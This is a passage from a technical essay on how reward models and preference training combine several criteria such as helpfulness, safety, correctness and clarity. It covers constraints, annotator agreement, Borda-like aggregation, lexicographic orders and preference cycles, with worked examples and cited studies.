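maximise E[s_help(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

where E is again an average over requests and responses, and b is the highest average cost that the developer accepts. To solve this, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that is never negative and sets the price of harm:

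min over the language model, max over λ, of −E[s_help(x, y)] + λ · (E[c(x, y)] − b)

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the language model to increase helpfulness and reduce cost at the current λ. The second raises λ if the average cost is above b and lowers it if the average is below. This amounts to a weighted sum whose weight is adjusted throughout training, with the developer choosing only the limit b.

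The constraint gives harmlessness priority only on average, so many very safe responses can make up for a few harmful ones. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response, but that is hard to guarantee in reinforcement learning. Which response in a pair wins also depends on the current value of λ. For example, if a developer maximised clarity under a constraint on correctness, response A would beat response B only while λ was above 3.

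Even when scores for separate criteria are added together, the choice of training pairs can give one criterion priority. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write the combined reward as a sum of helpfulness and safety scores. But in the experiments that motivate their method, the preferred response is always the highest-scoring safe one, so an unsafe response can't be preferred however helpful it is. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring unsafe one, if any are unsafe.

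Their results also show how much a model's behavior depends on which criteria it is trained on. Their starting model gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time. Training on safety alone raised this to 90.4%, but the model's answers won only 35.9% of helpfulness comparisons, where 50% means no change. Training on helpfulness alone raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the share of harmless answers to 30.0%. Training on both kinds of data gave 99.5% harmless answers and a 54.4% helpfulness win rate.

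Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining trade-off to the prompts. On prompts about safety, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 responses instead of 16 did not help. A rule for combining scores can only choose among the responses the model writes, so it cannot find one that is both safe and helpful if the model wrote none.

### One question or two

Dai and colleagues also directly compared separate labels with a single label. In their usual scheme, annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness, treating the two as independent. For the comparison, Dai and colleagues took responses from their first round of training and asked annotators for one overall preference instead.

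| | Asked separately | One combined preference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 69.00% on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety | 61.65% |
| Labels approved by the researchers in a 10% inspection | At least 90% | Below 80% |

A language model trained on the combined preferences with ordinary RLHF became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

The agreement figures are the most direct evidence that separate questions are easier. The differences look small partly because two people who guess at random agree half the time. If both answers to each question are equally common, agreement corrected for chance is about 0.38 for helpfulness, 0.33 for safety and 0.23 for the combined preference, none of which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

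But higher agreement on each question does not guarantee higher agreement on the final label. If agreement on the two questions were independent, two annotators would give the same answers to both only about 46% of the time. A fairer test, which Dai and colleagues do not report, would apply the same rule to each annotator's two answers and check how often the resulting labels match.

The inspection result is harder to interpret because the researchers normally rejected any batch with less than 90% approval, so "at least 90%" is partly a result of their quality control. They had also written two annotation guides for the separate questions because, in early consultations, annotators could find it hard to understand helpfulness and harmlessness as separate dimensions. Asking people to leave out part of their normal judgement does not automatically make a question easy.

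The training result does the least to isolate the effect of the label format, because the two models also differed in the number of preference models, the extra safe-or-unsafe marks used to train the cost model, and the training algorithm. Any of these could explain the gap in harmlessness. To isolate the format, a developer would have to keep the rest of the training as similar as possible.

Dai and colleagues did isolate the combination rule in another experiment. They kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the moving λ with a fixed weight, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the constraint when GPT-4 judged the answers. This supports adjusting the weight during training, but it isn't evidence about how to collect the labels, since both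 methods used the same ones.

### Image generators trained on several criteria

Developers of image generators have recently made a stronger argument, that choosing one winner per pair can train a model to do worse on some criteria. Suppose image 1 wins overall because it is prettier, although image 2 matches the prompt better. Training with DPO then makes everything about image 1 more likely and everything about image 2 less likely, including its better match to the prompt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this a reward conflict in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*.

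Jang and colleagues give the generator the result on each criterion during training. For the pair above, it receives image 1 with "win" for beauty and "lose" for matching the prompt, so it can learn what each criterion looks like. After training, the user asks for a win on every criterion. The training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human choices between images, and the team added results from four automatic scorers to each human choice.

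Researchers trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on equal amounts of data and measured how often each version's images beat the original model's, averaged over six automatic scorers.

| Training pairs | DPO with one winner | Results given by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67% | 81% |
| Only pairs without conflicts | 79% | Not reported |
| Only pairs with conflicts | 59% | 77% |

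Conflict pairs were worse training data than random pairs when each pair had a single winner, but nearly as good when each criterion had its own result. Avoiding conflicts also worked well for ordinary DPO, but it meant discarding 82% of the data.

This is good evidence that recording only a single winner discards useful information, but weaker evidence about human ratings. Apart from the original choice, the labels came from automatic scorers, and the same four scorers made up most of the evaluation. But the new method also beat ordinary DPO on the two scorers it had not used in training, so fitting to the training scorers doesn't fully explain the gain. On CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, it did slightly worse than DPO, at 57.6% against 60.4%.

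Xu and colleagues solved the same problem by removing the conflicts. They kept a pair only if one video scored at least as high as the other on every dimension. When they selected pairs by total score instead, training lowered the average score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697. Training on the filtered pairs raised it to 1.766. They used VisionReward both to select the pairs and to grade the results, so the improvement shows that the filter protects the measured criteria but doesn't show that viewers prefer the videos.

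In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) label each painting's attributes instead of picking winners. They worked with painting experts to define 246 pairs of good and bad attributes, then used an automatic system to label 10,277 paintings with them. One painting can have a good circular composition and also the fault that nothing breaks the circle. Training on a single label for the whole painting would either reward the fault or penalize the composition. Their method instead trains the generator towards the good attributes and away from the bad ones within the same image.

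### Buying back errors, and choosing weights

Critics of separate ratings can object that averaging them lets good style offset errors, so a well-written response with mistakes can beat a more accurate one. The problem grows with the number of style criteria. If a developer splits clarity into wording, layout and tone, style accounts for three of five criteria instead of one of three, so it counts for more in the average even though nobody decided it should.

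An average is even less meaningful when some axes describe a response rather than judge its quality. The two good summaries of the blue light passage average 3.4 and 3.2 over HelpSteer's five axes. The first would rank higher only because its language is more complex, which is not an advantage to most readers.

This is a good objection to averaging the ratings, but not to collecting them. A developer can leave out the descriptive axes, give correctness more weight or set a minimum for it. People who reuse the data may still average the ratings because that is easiest. Publishing a recommended rule for combining them would help.

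The other objection is that someone still has to choose the weights. Every rule above does depend on someone's choice. Equal weights are a choice, learned weights reflect the choices of the people who compared the outputs, and a constraint requires someone to set its limit. Separate ratings only postpone the decision about who should make the trade-off.

Separate ratings let a developer measure how much the choice of weights matters. Anyone with the ratings can double the weight of correctness, recompute the winners and count how many change. If only a few do, the choice has little effect on that dataset. If many do, the developer knows which pairs to examine before training. This check depends on accurate ratings, though, and it fails if annotators let one general impression determine all of them.

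## The case for a single overall judgement

Supporters of a single overall judgement want the annotator to weigh the criteria, because the annotator has just read the request and the responses. When each criterion is rated separately, somebody else combines the scores later, usually without seeing the responses.

Supporters of a single overall judgement mainly argue that the right trade-off depends on the request, as in the earlier examples of the drug dose and the film. A rating of 3 for correctness doesn't show whether B's small error is a wrong decimal place in the dose or a wrong year for the film, but an annotator who judges the whole response can take the difference into account.

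Criteria can also interact. Clear writing normally improves an answer, but if the answer explains the wrong way to wire a plug, clear writing makes it more dangerous because more readers can follow it. A weighted sum with fixed positive weights can't represent this, since it adds the same amount for each point of clarity whether or not the answer is correct. Annotators who give a single overall judgement can take the interaction into account even if they couldn't write a formula for it. They can also respond to qualities that the guideline writers forgot to list.

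The other argument is that reinforcement learning needs one number per response, and developers want that number to reflect how good the response is for the user. Annotators who give an overall judgement are estimating this directly. This only works if they want what users want and notice what users would eventually notice. For example, an annotator judging a response about medication has less reason to check the dose than a user who will take the drug.

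### The Aya instructions

Guideline writers can name criteria and still leave the final weighing to the annotator. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, did this when they compared Aya, a language model that follows instructions in 101 languages, with other models. Annotators chose the better of two responses or marked both as good or both as bad, and they were supposed to use ties sparingly. The instructions list four rules:

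- Task fulfilment is the most important.
- Grammar is the next deciding factor if both responses fulfil the task.
- Annotators should consider whether the sentences make sense.
- Personal preference about creativity can play a part once the other criteria are met.

The first two rules resemble a priority order with a cut-off, but the instructions don't cover a response that fulfils the task slightly better but is much worse written. Under the instructions, a response need not satisfy every rule, and annotators should choose the one that follows the guidelines "to the highest extent", which for most conflict pairs amounts to an overall judgement.

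For one Russian prompt, Aya's answer was longer and more elaborate than the other model's, but it contained grammar mistakes, repetition and poor reasoning. The annotators preferred the shorter answer. That seems sensible, but the label alone doesn't show which of these faults led to their choice.

Üstün and colleagues had annotators repeat 100 prompts in each of five comparisons. The two sets of labels agreed 67.4% of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.38. NVIDIA obtained a higher kappa of 0.489 with a written order, but the languages, outputs and version of kappa all differ, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the instructions.

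### How listeners combine criteria

Researchers can try to reconstruct an overall judgement by asking the same people about each criterion. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this for speech in *SpeechCritic*. Listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it, and first chose the better version overall, with no option to tie. They then compared the versions on five dimensions, with ties allowed: similarity to the original speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artefacts such as clicks. Three native Japanese speakers judged most pairs.

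Huo and colleagues turned the votes on each dimension d into a score and added up the five scores:

v_d = (f_d − g_d) / R

S = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅

Here f_d and g_d are the numbers of listeners who preferred the first and second versions on dimension d, and R is the number of listeners. A tie adds nothing. Suppose two of three listeners prefer the first version's speaker similarity, all three prefer the second version's timing, one prefers the second version's emotion, and every other vote is a tie. The scores are 2/3, −1 and −1/3, so S is −2/3 and the second version should win.

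To turn S into a prediction, they fitted

P(first version wins) = σ(α + βS)

where α and β are two numbers estimated from the data and the winner is the majority's overall choice. On pairs left out of the fitting, this equal-weight formula predicted the winner 93.0% of the time. A more flexible model, which could give each dimension its own weight and also used the tie rates, reached 92.1%. With 302 pairs, the difference is about three pairs. On 293 English–Spanish pairs, where listeners agreed less, the equal-weight formula reached 82.6%.

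A developer of dubbing software therefore has little reason to rank these five dimensions, since counting votes equally across them reproduces most overall choices. Huo and colleagues told their AI judge to go by the most consequential differences and not to count the dimensions each version had won, although counting would have predicted the human listeners' choices fairly well.

Dimensions with equal weights can still have unequal influence. In the Japanese test set, the majority vote was a tie on audio artefacts in 88% of comparisons but on emotion in only 25%, so emotion affected many more results.

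The 93.0% also doesn't show how listeners resolved conflicts, because Huo and colleagues do not report how many pairs were conflict pairs. Changing the weights can't change the winner on any other pair. Suppose the formula predicted all those other pairs correctly. It would then have been right on only 65% of the conflict pairs if they made up a fifth of all pairs, and on 86% if they made up half.

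Learned weights might also have failed to help because there was too little training data, only about 240 pairs in each round of fitting. Or the dimensions may be correlated. If a version that is better on one dimension is usually better on the others, changing the weights rarely changes the winner. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives an extreme example from text. An AI judge scored about 6.2 million responses on four aspects, and the correlations between aspects ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, so the average was close to a single measure of quality. An AI judge may separate criteria less well than people do, but the example shows how equal weights can work well even when people don't weigh the criteria equally.

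*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a larger study of synthetic speech by Anand, Sankar and colleagues, collected more than 120,000 comparisons in ten Indian languages from over 1,900 listeners. Listeners had to lock in their overall choice before they saw six questions about specific qualities. A model trained on the answers in some languages predicted the overall choice in others with 86.1% accuracy. Expressiveness and intelligibility contributed most to its predictions, while background noise and "hallucinations", meaning skipped words or unintended sounds, contributed least.

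Anand and colleagues warn that this doesn't make noise and hallucinations unimportant. Most systems did well on both, so these qualities seldom distinguished one recording from another. The same caution applies to VisionReward's tiny weights for safety, and to safety and factual accuracy in text.

There are other reasons not to extend the speech results to safety or factual accuracy. Huo and colleagues told listeners to ignore the translation's accuracy, so their data contain no trade-off between style and accuracy. Listeners can hear bad timing, whereas an annotator may have to look up a fact. A serious factual error or a dangerous instruction can also outweigh any number of small advantages, and counting votes doesn't allow for that.

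### Errors that overall scores miss

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors lower an overall score for text. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, drawn from four language models and from human-written references. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important, while imagining how happy they would be to receive each one.

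The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. The weight of an error is the expected drop in the overall score when it is present. Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, even though annotators marked refusals in only about 2% of outputs. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request, each marked in about 6%, had much smaller weights. The four types with zero weight, which included harmfulness, each occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so we can infer little from the experiment about how annotators would treat them.

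Annotators may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them much, or because they didn't notice them. A second experiment in the same paper suggests that many errors went unnoticed. When the researchers carefully checked a sample of ordinary outputs, they found factual errors in 20.3%, while crowdworkers had marked them in 4.3%. Annotators were also more likely to miss errors in assertive answers.

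Noisy error marks would also reduce the weight in the regression. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about any other type, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. The regression therefore probably understates how much annotators would care about an error if someone pointed it out, but that doesn't help a developer who trains on the overall scores.

Asking annotators to check for errors first changed the overall scores. Falcon 40B misrepresented the request in 8.1% of its outputs and MPT 30B in 3.1%, yet annotators who gave only an overall score rated Falcon slightly higher, with an average of 3.79 against 3.76. Annotators who had just checked the outputs for errors rated Falcon lower, at 3.66 against 3.77. The differences are small and the models are old, but the results suggest that an overall judgement depends partly on what annotators have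 been asked to look for.

### What one label cannot show

A's weighted lead over B was w₂ − 3w₃, where w₂ is the weight on correctness and w₃ is the weight on clarity. If an annotator chooses B, a developer who knows the ratings can infer only that w₂ is less than 3w₃. A developer who has only the label can't even infer that, because the annotator may have missed B's error. This is an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the same data equally well.

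Suppose one annotator gives correctness ten times the weight of clarity, and another does the reverse. The first prefers A by 7 points and the second prefers B by 29. If the workforce contains equal numbers of each, half the labels favour A and half favour B, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two responses have the same score. The reward model would learn the same thing from annotators who flipped coins, even though every annotator here has a firm and consistent preference.

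Labels on other pairs can also affect the result. For example, there could be a response D that is as accurate as A but even harder to follow, with ratings of 4, 4 and 1, and 40% of annotators could favour correctness while 60% favour clarity.

| Pair | Choice of those who favour correctness (40%) | Choice of those who favour clarity (60%) | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | B, with 60% |
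| A and D | A | A | A, with 100% |
| B and D | D | B | B, with 60% |

B wins both of its comparisons by majority vote. But a Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all three pairs ranks A first, because A wins 70% of its comparisons on average and B wins 60%. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result that the model ranks outputs by their average win rate against all the others, even with unlimited data, if pairs are drawn at random and each output can have any score.

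This average is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes Bradley-Terry training as an approximate form of Borda voting. A developer who collects overall choices has therefore adopted a voting rule, probably unintentionally. In this example, including the poor response D is enough to put A above B.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of disagreement among seven students, who read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each pair on five dimensions and overall, without ties. Readers agreed with each other on 53.8% of choices, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet in the analysis, individual readers showed recurring patterns in how they weighted the dimensions. One reader preferred the stories from reasoning models 80% of the time, and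 another only 36.7%.

Seven readers are too few to establish distinct groups, and some of the disagreement was probably noise. But the researchers could look for these patterns only because the readers answered questions about each dimension and the data recorded who gave each answer. Anonymous overall choices would have shown only low agreement.

Overall rankings of models can hide trade-offs in the same way. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), one Mistral model came second for how smoothly it interacted with users but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

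### Can justifications or more labels recover the weights?

One reply is to ask annotators to explain their choices, which can help with a single pair. If an annotator writes that B gets a date wrong but is much easier to read, the developer knows that the annotator noticed the error and accepted it. The developer still doesn't know how much clearer B had to be to make up for the error. In the story experiment, 112 written justifications fitted the weighting patterns, but the researchers also needed the separate answers to estimate those patterns.

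People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking annotators to justify their scores would fully reveal their biases, and the students in Tversky's experiment were almost certain that their intransitive choices had been transitive. Justifications are useful for finding missed errors, but developers shouldn't treat them as measurements of how much weight annotators give each criterion.

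Another reply is to collect more labels, which works if the developer also has ratings for each criterion and knows which annotator gave each label. Someone who chooses A over B gives correctness more than three times the weight of clarity. If the same person then accepts a one-point loss on correctness for a four-point gain on clarity, the ratio must be below four. Enough consistent choices on conflict pairs would narrow the range further, as long as the person used the same weights for every request. The best argument for overall judgements is that people should weight the criteria differently for different requests.

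Without separate ratings for each criterion, collecting more labels only measures the split between annotators more precisely. If 40% of annotators choose A, even a million labels won't show whether those annotators care more about accuracy or the others missed an error in B. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, their method detected that the two aims conflicted. A developer can use it to find disputed outputs, but would still have to ask the annotators more questions to learn which criterion caused the dispute.

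## What a reward model can learn from a priority order

A reward model gives each output a single number, so it can learn a priority order exactly only if some score S satisfies S(y) > S(z) whenever output y beats output z. Whether such a score exists depends on how finely annotators measure the criteria.

### Continuous criteria

If the criteria can take any value in a range, no single score can reproduce the priority order. Debreu published the argument in 1954, and Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) extends it to a wider class of orders. Suppose correctness comes first and clarity second, and each can take any value from 0 to 1. Assume for contradiction that some score S reproduces the order.

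1. For any level of correctness r, compare the output (r, 0), which has no clarity, with (r, 1), which is perfectly clear. They tie on correctness and the second is clearer, so S(r, 1) is greater than S(r, 0). The two scores mark out an interval on the number line.
2. Take a higher level of correctness, q. The output (q, 0) beats (r, 1), so the whole interval for q lies above the whole interval for r. No two intervals overlap.
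3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and because the intervals don't overlap, each level of correctness has a fraction of its own.
4. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, but they can't do this with all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so S cannot exist.

Banerjee shows that the top entry in a priority order can itself combine several criteria. For example, a car buyer might first compare cars on an overall value that combines safety and mileage, then use mileage alone to break ties. NVIDIA's newer guidelines have the same structure, with an overall helpfulness rating placed above correctness. They would face the same problem if annotators could give any decimal as a rating.

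### Five-point ratings

Annotators usually give whole numbers from 1 to 5, and then a weighted sum can reproduce the order exactly. With four criteria, use

S(y) = 125·t₁(y) + 25·t₂(y) + 5·t₃(y) + t₄(y)

A one-point lead on the first criterion adds 125 to the score. The other three criteria can offset at most four points each, or 4 × (25 + 5 + 1) = 124, so the first criterion always decides unless it is tied. The second and third criteria outweigh those below them in the same way, because 25 is more than 4 × (5 + 1) = 24 and 5 is more than 4. The formula works like counting in base five, giving each of the 625 possible sets of ratings its own whole number from 156 to 780.

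In the example of responses A and B, the three criteria have weights of 25, 5 and 1. Response A, rated 4, 4 and 2, scores 122, and response B, rated 4, 3 and 5, scores 120. The more accurate response scores higher, as the order requires.

The weights depend on the scale as well as on the order. If a developer averages the ratings of three annotators, each criterion has 13 possible levels, a third of a point apart, instead of five. The weights then have to be 2,197, 169, 13 and 1. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, prove a general version for two criteria. A weighted sum reproduces the order if the weight on the first criterion is greater than 2M/g, where M is the largest absolute value of the second score and g is the smallest possible gap on the first. As g approaches zero, the required weight grows without limit, and the finite case approaches Debreu's, in which no numerical score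 can reproduce the order.

A coarse scale also makes a strict order more reasonable. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that refusing all trade-offs is a problem mainly when differences are marginal. Two phones usually differ substantially in price and storage, so choosing between them by a strict order rarely produces an absurd choice. Whole-number ratings hide only some marginal differences, because two responses that are almost equally correct may still be rated 3 and 4.

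### Weight and confidence

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is harder than ranking outputs, because the difference between two outputs' scores also sets the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. That difference equals the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability of winning and its probability of losing. If a one-point lead on the top criterion has log-odds of 5, the weights determine the log-odds for a one-point lead on each of the other criteria.

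| Criterion | Weight | Log-odds of a one-point lead, all else equal | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 125 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Second | 25 | 1 | 73% |
| Third | 5 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.04 | 51% |

If two responses differ only on the fourth criterion, annotators who follow the guidelines should always choose the better one, but the model gives it a probability close to 50%. The model also gives only 51% to a response rated 2, 1, 1 and 1 against one rated 1, 5, 5 and 5, although the first should always win under the priority order. Raising all the weights doesn't solve the problem neatly, because for a one-point lead on the fourth criterion to give a 99% probability, a one-point lead on the first would need log-odds of about 574.

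A low weight in this model can therefore mean either that a criterion ranks low or that annotators apply it inconsistently. Representing a priority order requires separating the two, because a criterion that ranks last can still be easy to judge when the responses don't differ on any higher-ranked criterion.

How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling uses only their order, so a lead of 0.04 is enough if the reward model's errors are smaller than that. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the lead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the best solution to the objective with a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by exp(s/β) and then rescales. If β is 0.1, a one-point lead on the fourth criterion multiplies the ratio of an output's probability to its rival's by about 1.5. The same lead on the first criterion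 multiplies that ratio by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and no value of β makes both effects moderate.

### Why perfect labels push the weights up

If every label follows the priority order, training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by scaling up the weights. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair falls as the preferred output's lead in score grows, but it never reaches zero. Once the weights rank every pair correctly, doubling them all doubles every lead and lowers every loss.

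*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a model that adds up weighted inputs can fit every label, training keeps increasing the weights, but their ratios settle. They settle on the ratios that make the preferred response's smallest lead over the other response as large as possible for the overall size of the weights. Suppose the labels follow a strict priority order over four criteria, each scored on a five-point scale. For the smallest lead to be at least 1, the fourth weight must be at least 1, the third at least 1 + 4 × 1 = 5, the second at least 1 + 4 × (5 + 1) = 25 and the first at least 1 + 4 × (25 + 5 + 1) = 125. With every possible pair in the data, the training algorithm would eventually find the ratios 125:25:5:1 by itself.

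Soudry and colleagues show that the ratios between the weights converge slowly, only logarithmically in the loss, so a developer who stops training at a sensible point may get ratios quite different from the limiting ones. Real reward models also take text as input rather than ratings, so they have to learn the criteria as well as the weights.

Developers usually stop the weights from growing with regularisation, an extra term in the loss that penalises large weights or extreme predictions. A common version adds (c/2)·w² for each weight w. With a single criterion, a one-point lead and c = 0.01, the weight stops at about 3.4, which gives a 97% preference. With c = 0.001, it stops at about 5.2, which gives 99.5%. The labels are unanimous in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes from the developer's choice of c. A penalty may also reduce accuracy on the narrowest wins, such as 2,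 1, 1, 1 against 1, 5, 5, 5, where a small change in the ratios between weights reverses the result.

Other methods act on the predictions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that grows as a predicted preference approaches certainty, and proves that the best prediction is then always below 100%. *SoliReward* adds training pairs that annotators marked as ties, which pull scores together. The resulting reward model was about as accurate as one trained without ties, but the video generator trained on it did better because the top scores were less spread out.

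DPO has the same weakness, and its penalty doesn't remove it. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that if annotators always prefer one output, the DPO loss keeps falling until the model never produces the other. A larger β only slows this. Worse, the loss can reach its minimum even if the model also makes the preferred outputs extremely rare, as long as their probability isn't zero.

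### Rating errors at the top of the order

Disagreement between annotators also stops the weights from growing. If 10% of labels on a kind of pair go the other way, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority preference a probability of 90%, or log-odds of 2.2. Under a priority order, errors soften the preferences and also change which criterion decides.

Suppose two responses are truly tied on the top criterion. An annotator misreads each of them by one point upwards with probability 0.2 and by one point downwards with probability 0.2, independently. The annotator records a tie if both readings are right, both are too high or both are too low:

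0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

In the other 56% of cases, an error settles the label and the annotator never reaches the second criterion, no matter how far apart the responses are on it. If B is clearly better on that criterion, it should win every time, but it wins only the 44% of cases where the readings tie and half of the rest, or 72% in total.

The same errors affect pairs in which the other response, A, really is better on the top criterion.

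| A's true lead on the top criterion | Readings tie | B wins, being better on the second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 44% | 72% |
| 1 point | 24% | 28% |
| 2 points | 4% | 4% |

A one-point tolerance would let the lower-priority criterion decide 92% of the truly tied pairs, but it would also let that criterion decide 72% of the pairs in which A is truly one point ahead. A tolerance can also produce preference cycles.

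Averaging several annotators' ratings before applying the order makes the problem worse, even though the averages are more accurate. With three annotators per response, the averages tie exactly only 26% of the time, and B wins 63% of the labels. If each annotator instead applies the order to their own ratings and the three then vote, B wins 81%. A developer who collects separate ratings and wants a strict order should therefore apply it to each annotator's ratings before combining the results, at least when the errors are independent.

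The example assumes that annotators read the second criterion perfectly, which makes the rule look better than it would in practice. It also assumes a fairly high error rate. With an error probability of 0.05 each way, the readings would tie 81.5% of the time. Even so, a strict order gives the most weight to small differences on the top criterion, which are the differences annotators are most likely to get wrong.

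### Trade-offs that nobody chose

Strict priority labels contain no information about how much clarity would make up for a loss of correctness, because under the rule no amount would. Weights of 125:25:5:1 and 1,000:100:10:1 give the same winner in every pair, so a developer cannot use the labels, however many there are, to determine which weights are closer to what users want.

A reward model trained on a priority order still trades correctness against clarity at a fixed rate. It estimates correctness from the text, and its estimates can fall between whole numbers. Suppose it has learned weights of 5 for correctness and 1 for clarity. If one response is 0.1 points more correct and another is four points clearer, the clearer one wins by 4 to 0.5. The 5:1 ratio comes from the number of steps on the rating scale, not from anyone's decision about how much clarity a point of correctness is worth.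 Annotators with the same values who used a ten-point scale would have produced a ratio of 10:1.

Errors also create an exchange rate between the criteria. In the noisy example, a response with a true one-point lead on the top criterion won 72% of the time against a response that was better on the second criterion. From the labels alone, people appear to care about both criteria, and somewhat more about the first.

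The data also contain little information about the lower criteria. If ratings from 1 to 5 were equally likely and independent, two random responses would tie on the first three criteria in only 0.8% of pairs. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, the fourth criterion could matter in about 800. Real ratings bunch together, so ties are more common than this, but a reward model will still learn much less about the bottom of a strict list than about the top.

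### Cycles

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't reproduce a cycle of preferences in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, as long as no pair is evenly split, some reward model agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the responses can be ranked from best to worst, and any scores that follow this ranking will match the majority preferences.

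Annotators' combined preferences contain no cycles if everyone uses the same strict priority order and gives the same ratings, but they can contain cycles if each annotator has their own strict order.

| Response | Instruction following | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| V | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator who puts instruction following first ranks the responses U, V, W. One who puts correctness first ranks them V, W, U, and one who puts clarity first ranks them W, U, V. U beats V, V beats W and W beats U, each by two votes to one. Each annotator is consistent, but a Bradley-Terry model trained equally on the three pairs gives every response the same score. This is a good argument for writing one priority order into the guidelines.

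Liu and colleagues estimate how common such cycles are. With three responses, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings in a population produce one. If each annotator draws a ranking at random and no response is overwhelmingly favoured, the probability of at least one cycle rises quickly towards 100% as the number of responses grows. The problem for reward models is smaller than these figures suggest, because a single cycle among hundreds of responses counts as a failure even if the reward model agrees with the majority on nearly every pair. Annotators who follow shared guidelines also don't draw their rankings at random.

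Developers who expect many preference cycles can train a model that reads two outputs together and predicts which one people would prefer, because such a model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, uses this kind of model to look for a language model whose outputs are preferred as often as possible over those of whichever competing model does best against it.

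### Learning several rewards in order

Another option is to give the reward model several scores and a rule for reading them in order. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, do this with a method called LORI. For each position k in the order, it learns a reward function rₖ, a tolerance εₖ and a consistency αₖ. The probability that y is noticeably better than z at position k is

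pₖ = σ(αₖ · [rₖ(y) − rₖ(z) − εₖ])

The probability qₖ that z is noticeably better has the same form with y and z exchanged, and what remains, 1 − pₖ − qₖ, is the probability of a tie. With two reward functions,

P(y beats z) = p₁ + (1 − p₁ − q₁) · p₂

So y wins either on the first reward or, after a tie there, on the second.

This model separates a reward's importance from confidence in the preference. With both tolerances set to 1 and both consistencies set to 5, y wins at least 99.3% of the time if it leads by two points on the first reward, whatever the second reward is. If the two outputs are level on the first reward and y leads by two points on the second, y still wins 98.7% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with a single score can't be nearly certain in both cases and also follow the priority order when the rewards conflict.

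LORI needs only people's choices to infer the criteria, their order of priority and how large a difference has to be before it counts. Because it includes these tolerances, it can also represent some cyclic preferences.

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a threshold and, once it was, to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted 92.4% of new choices correctly, compared with 89.1% for a method that learns a single reward. The researchers then trained treatment policies on the learned rewards. Judged by the experts' criteria, LORI's policy did better than the clinicians' simulated policy 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy.

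The advantage is modest, and the test favoured LORI because the researchers generated the experts' choices with LORI's own formula. The results also varied a lot over the five runs. Still, a single reward got nearly nine in ten choices right, which is better than the impossibility results might suggest.

The second example uses about 2.45 million comparisons implied by real decisions about allocating donor livers in the United States in 2019. Hüyük and colleagues described each possible match by need (how long the patient would survive without a transplant) and benefit (how many days the liver would add). With the single-reward method, they found that one day's difference in need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. With LORI, they found that need came first, and that no benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

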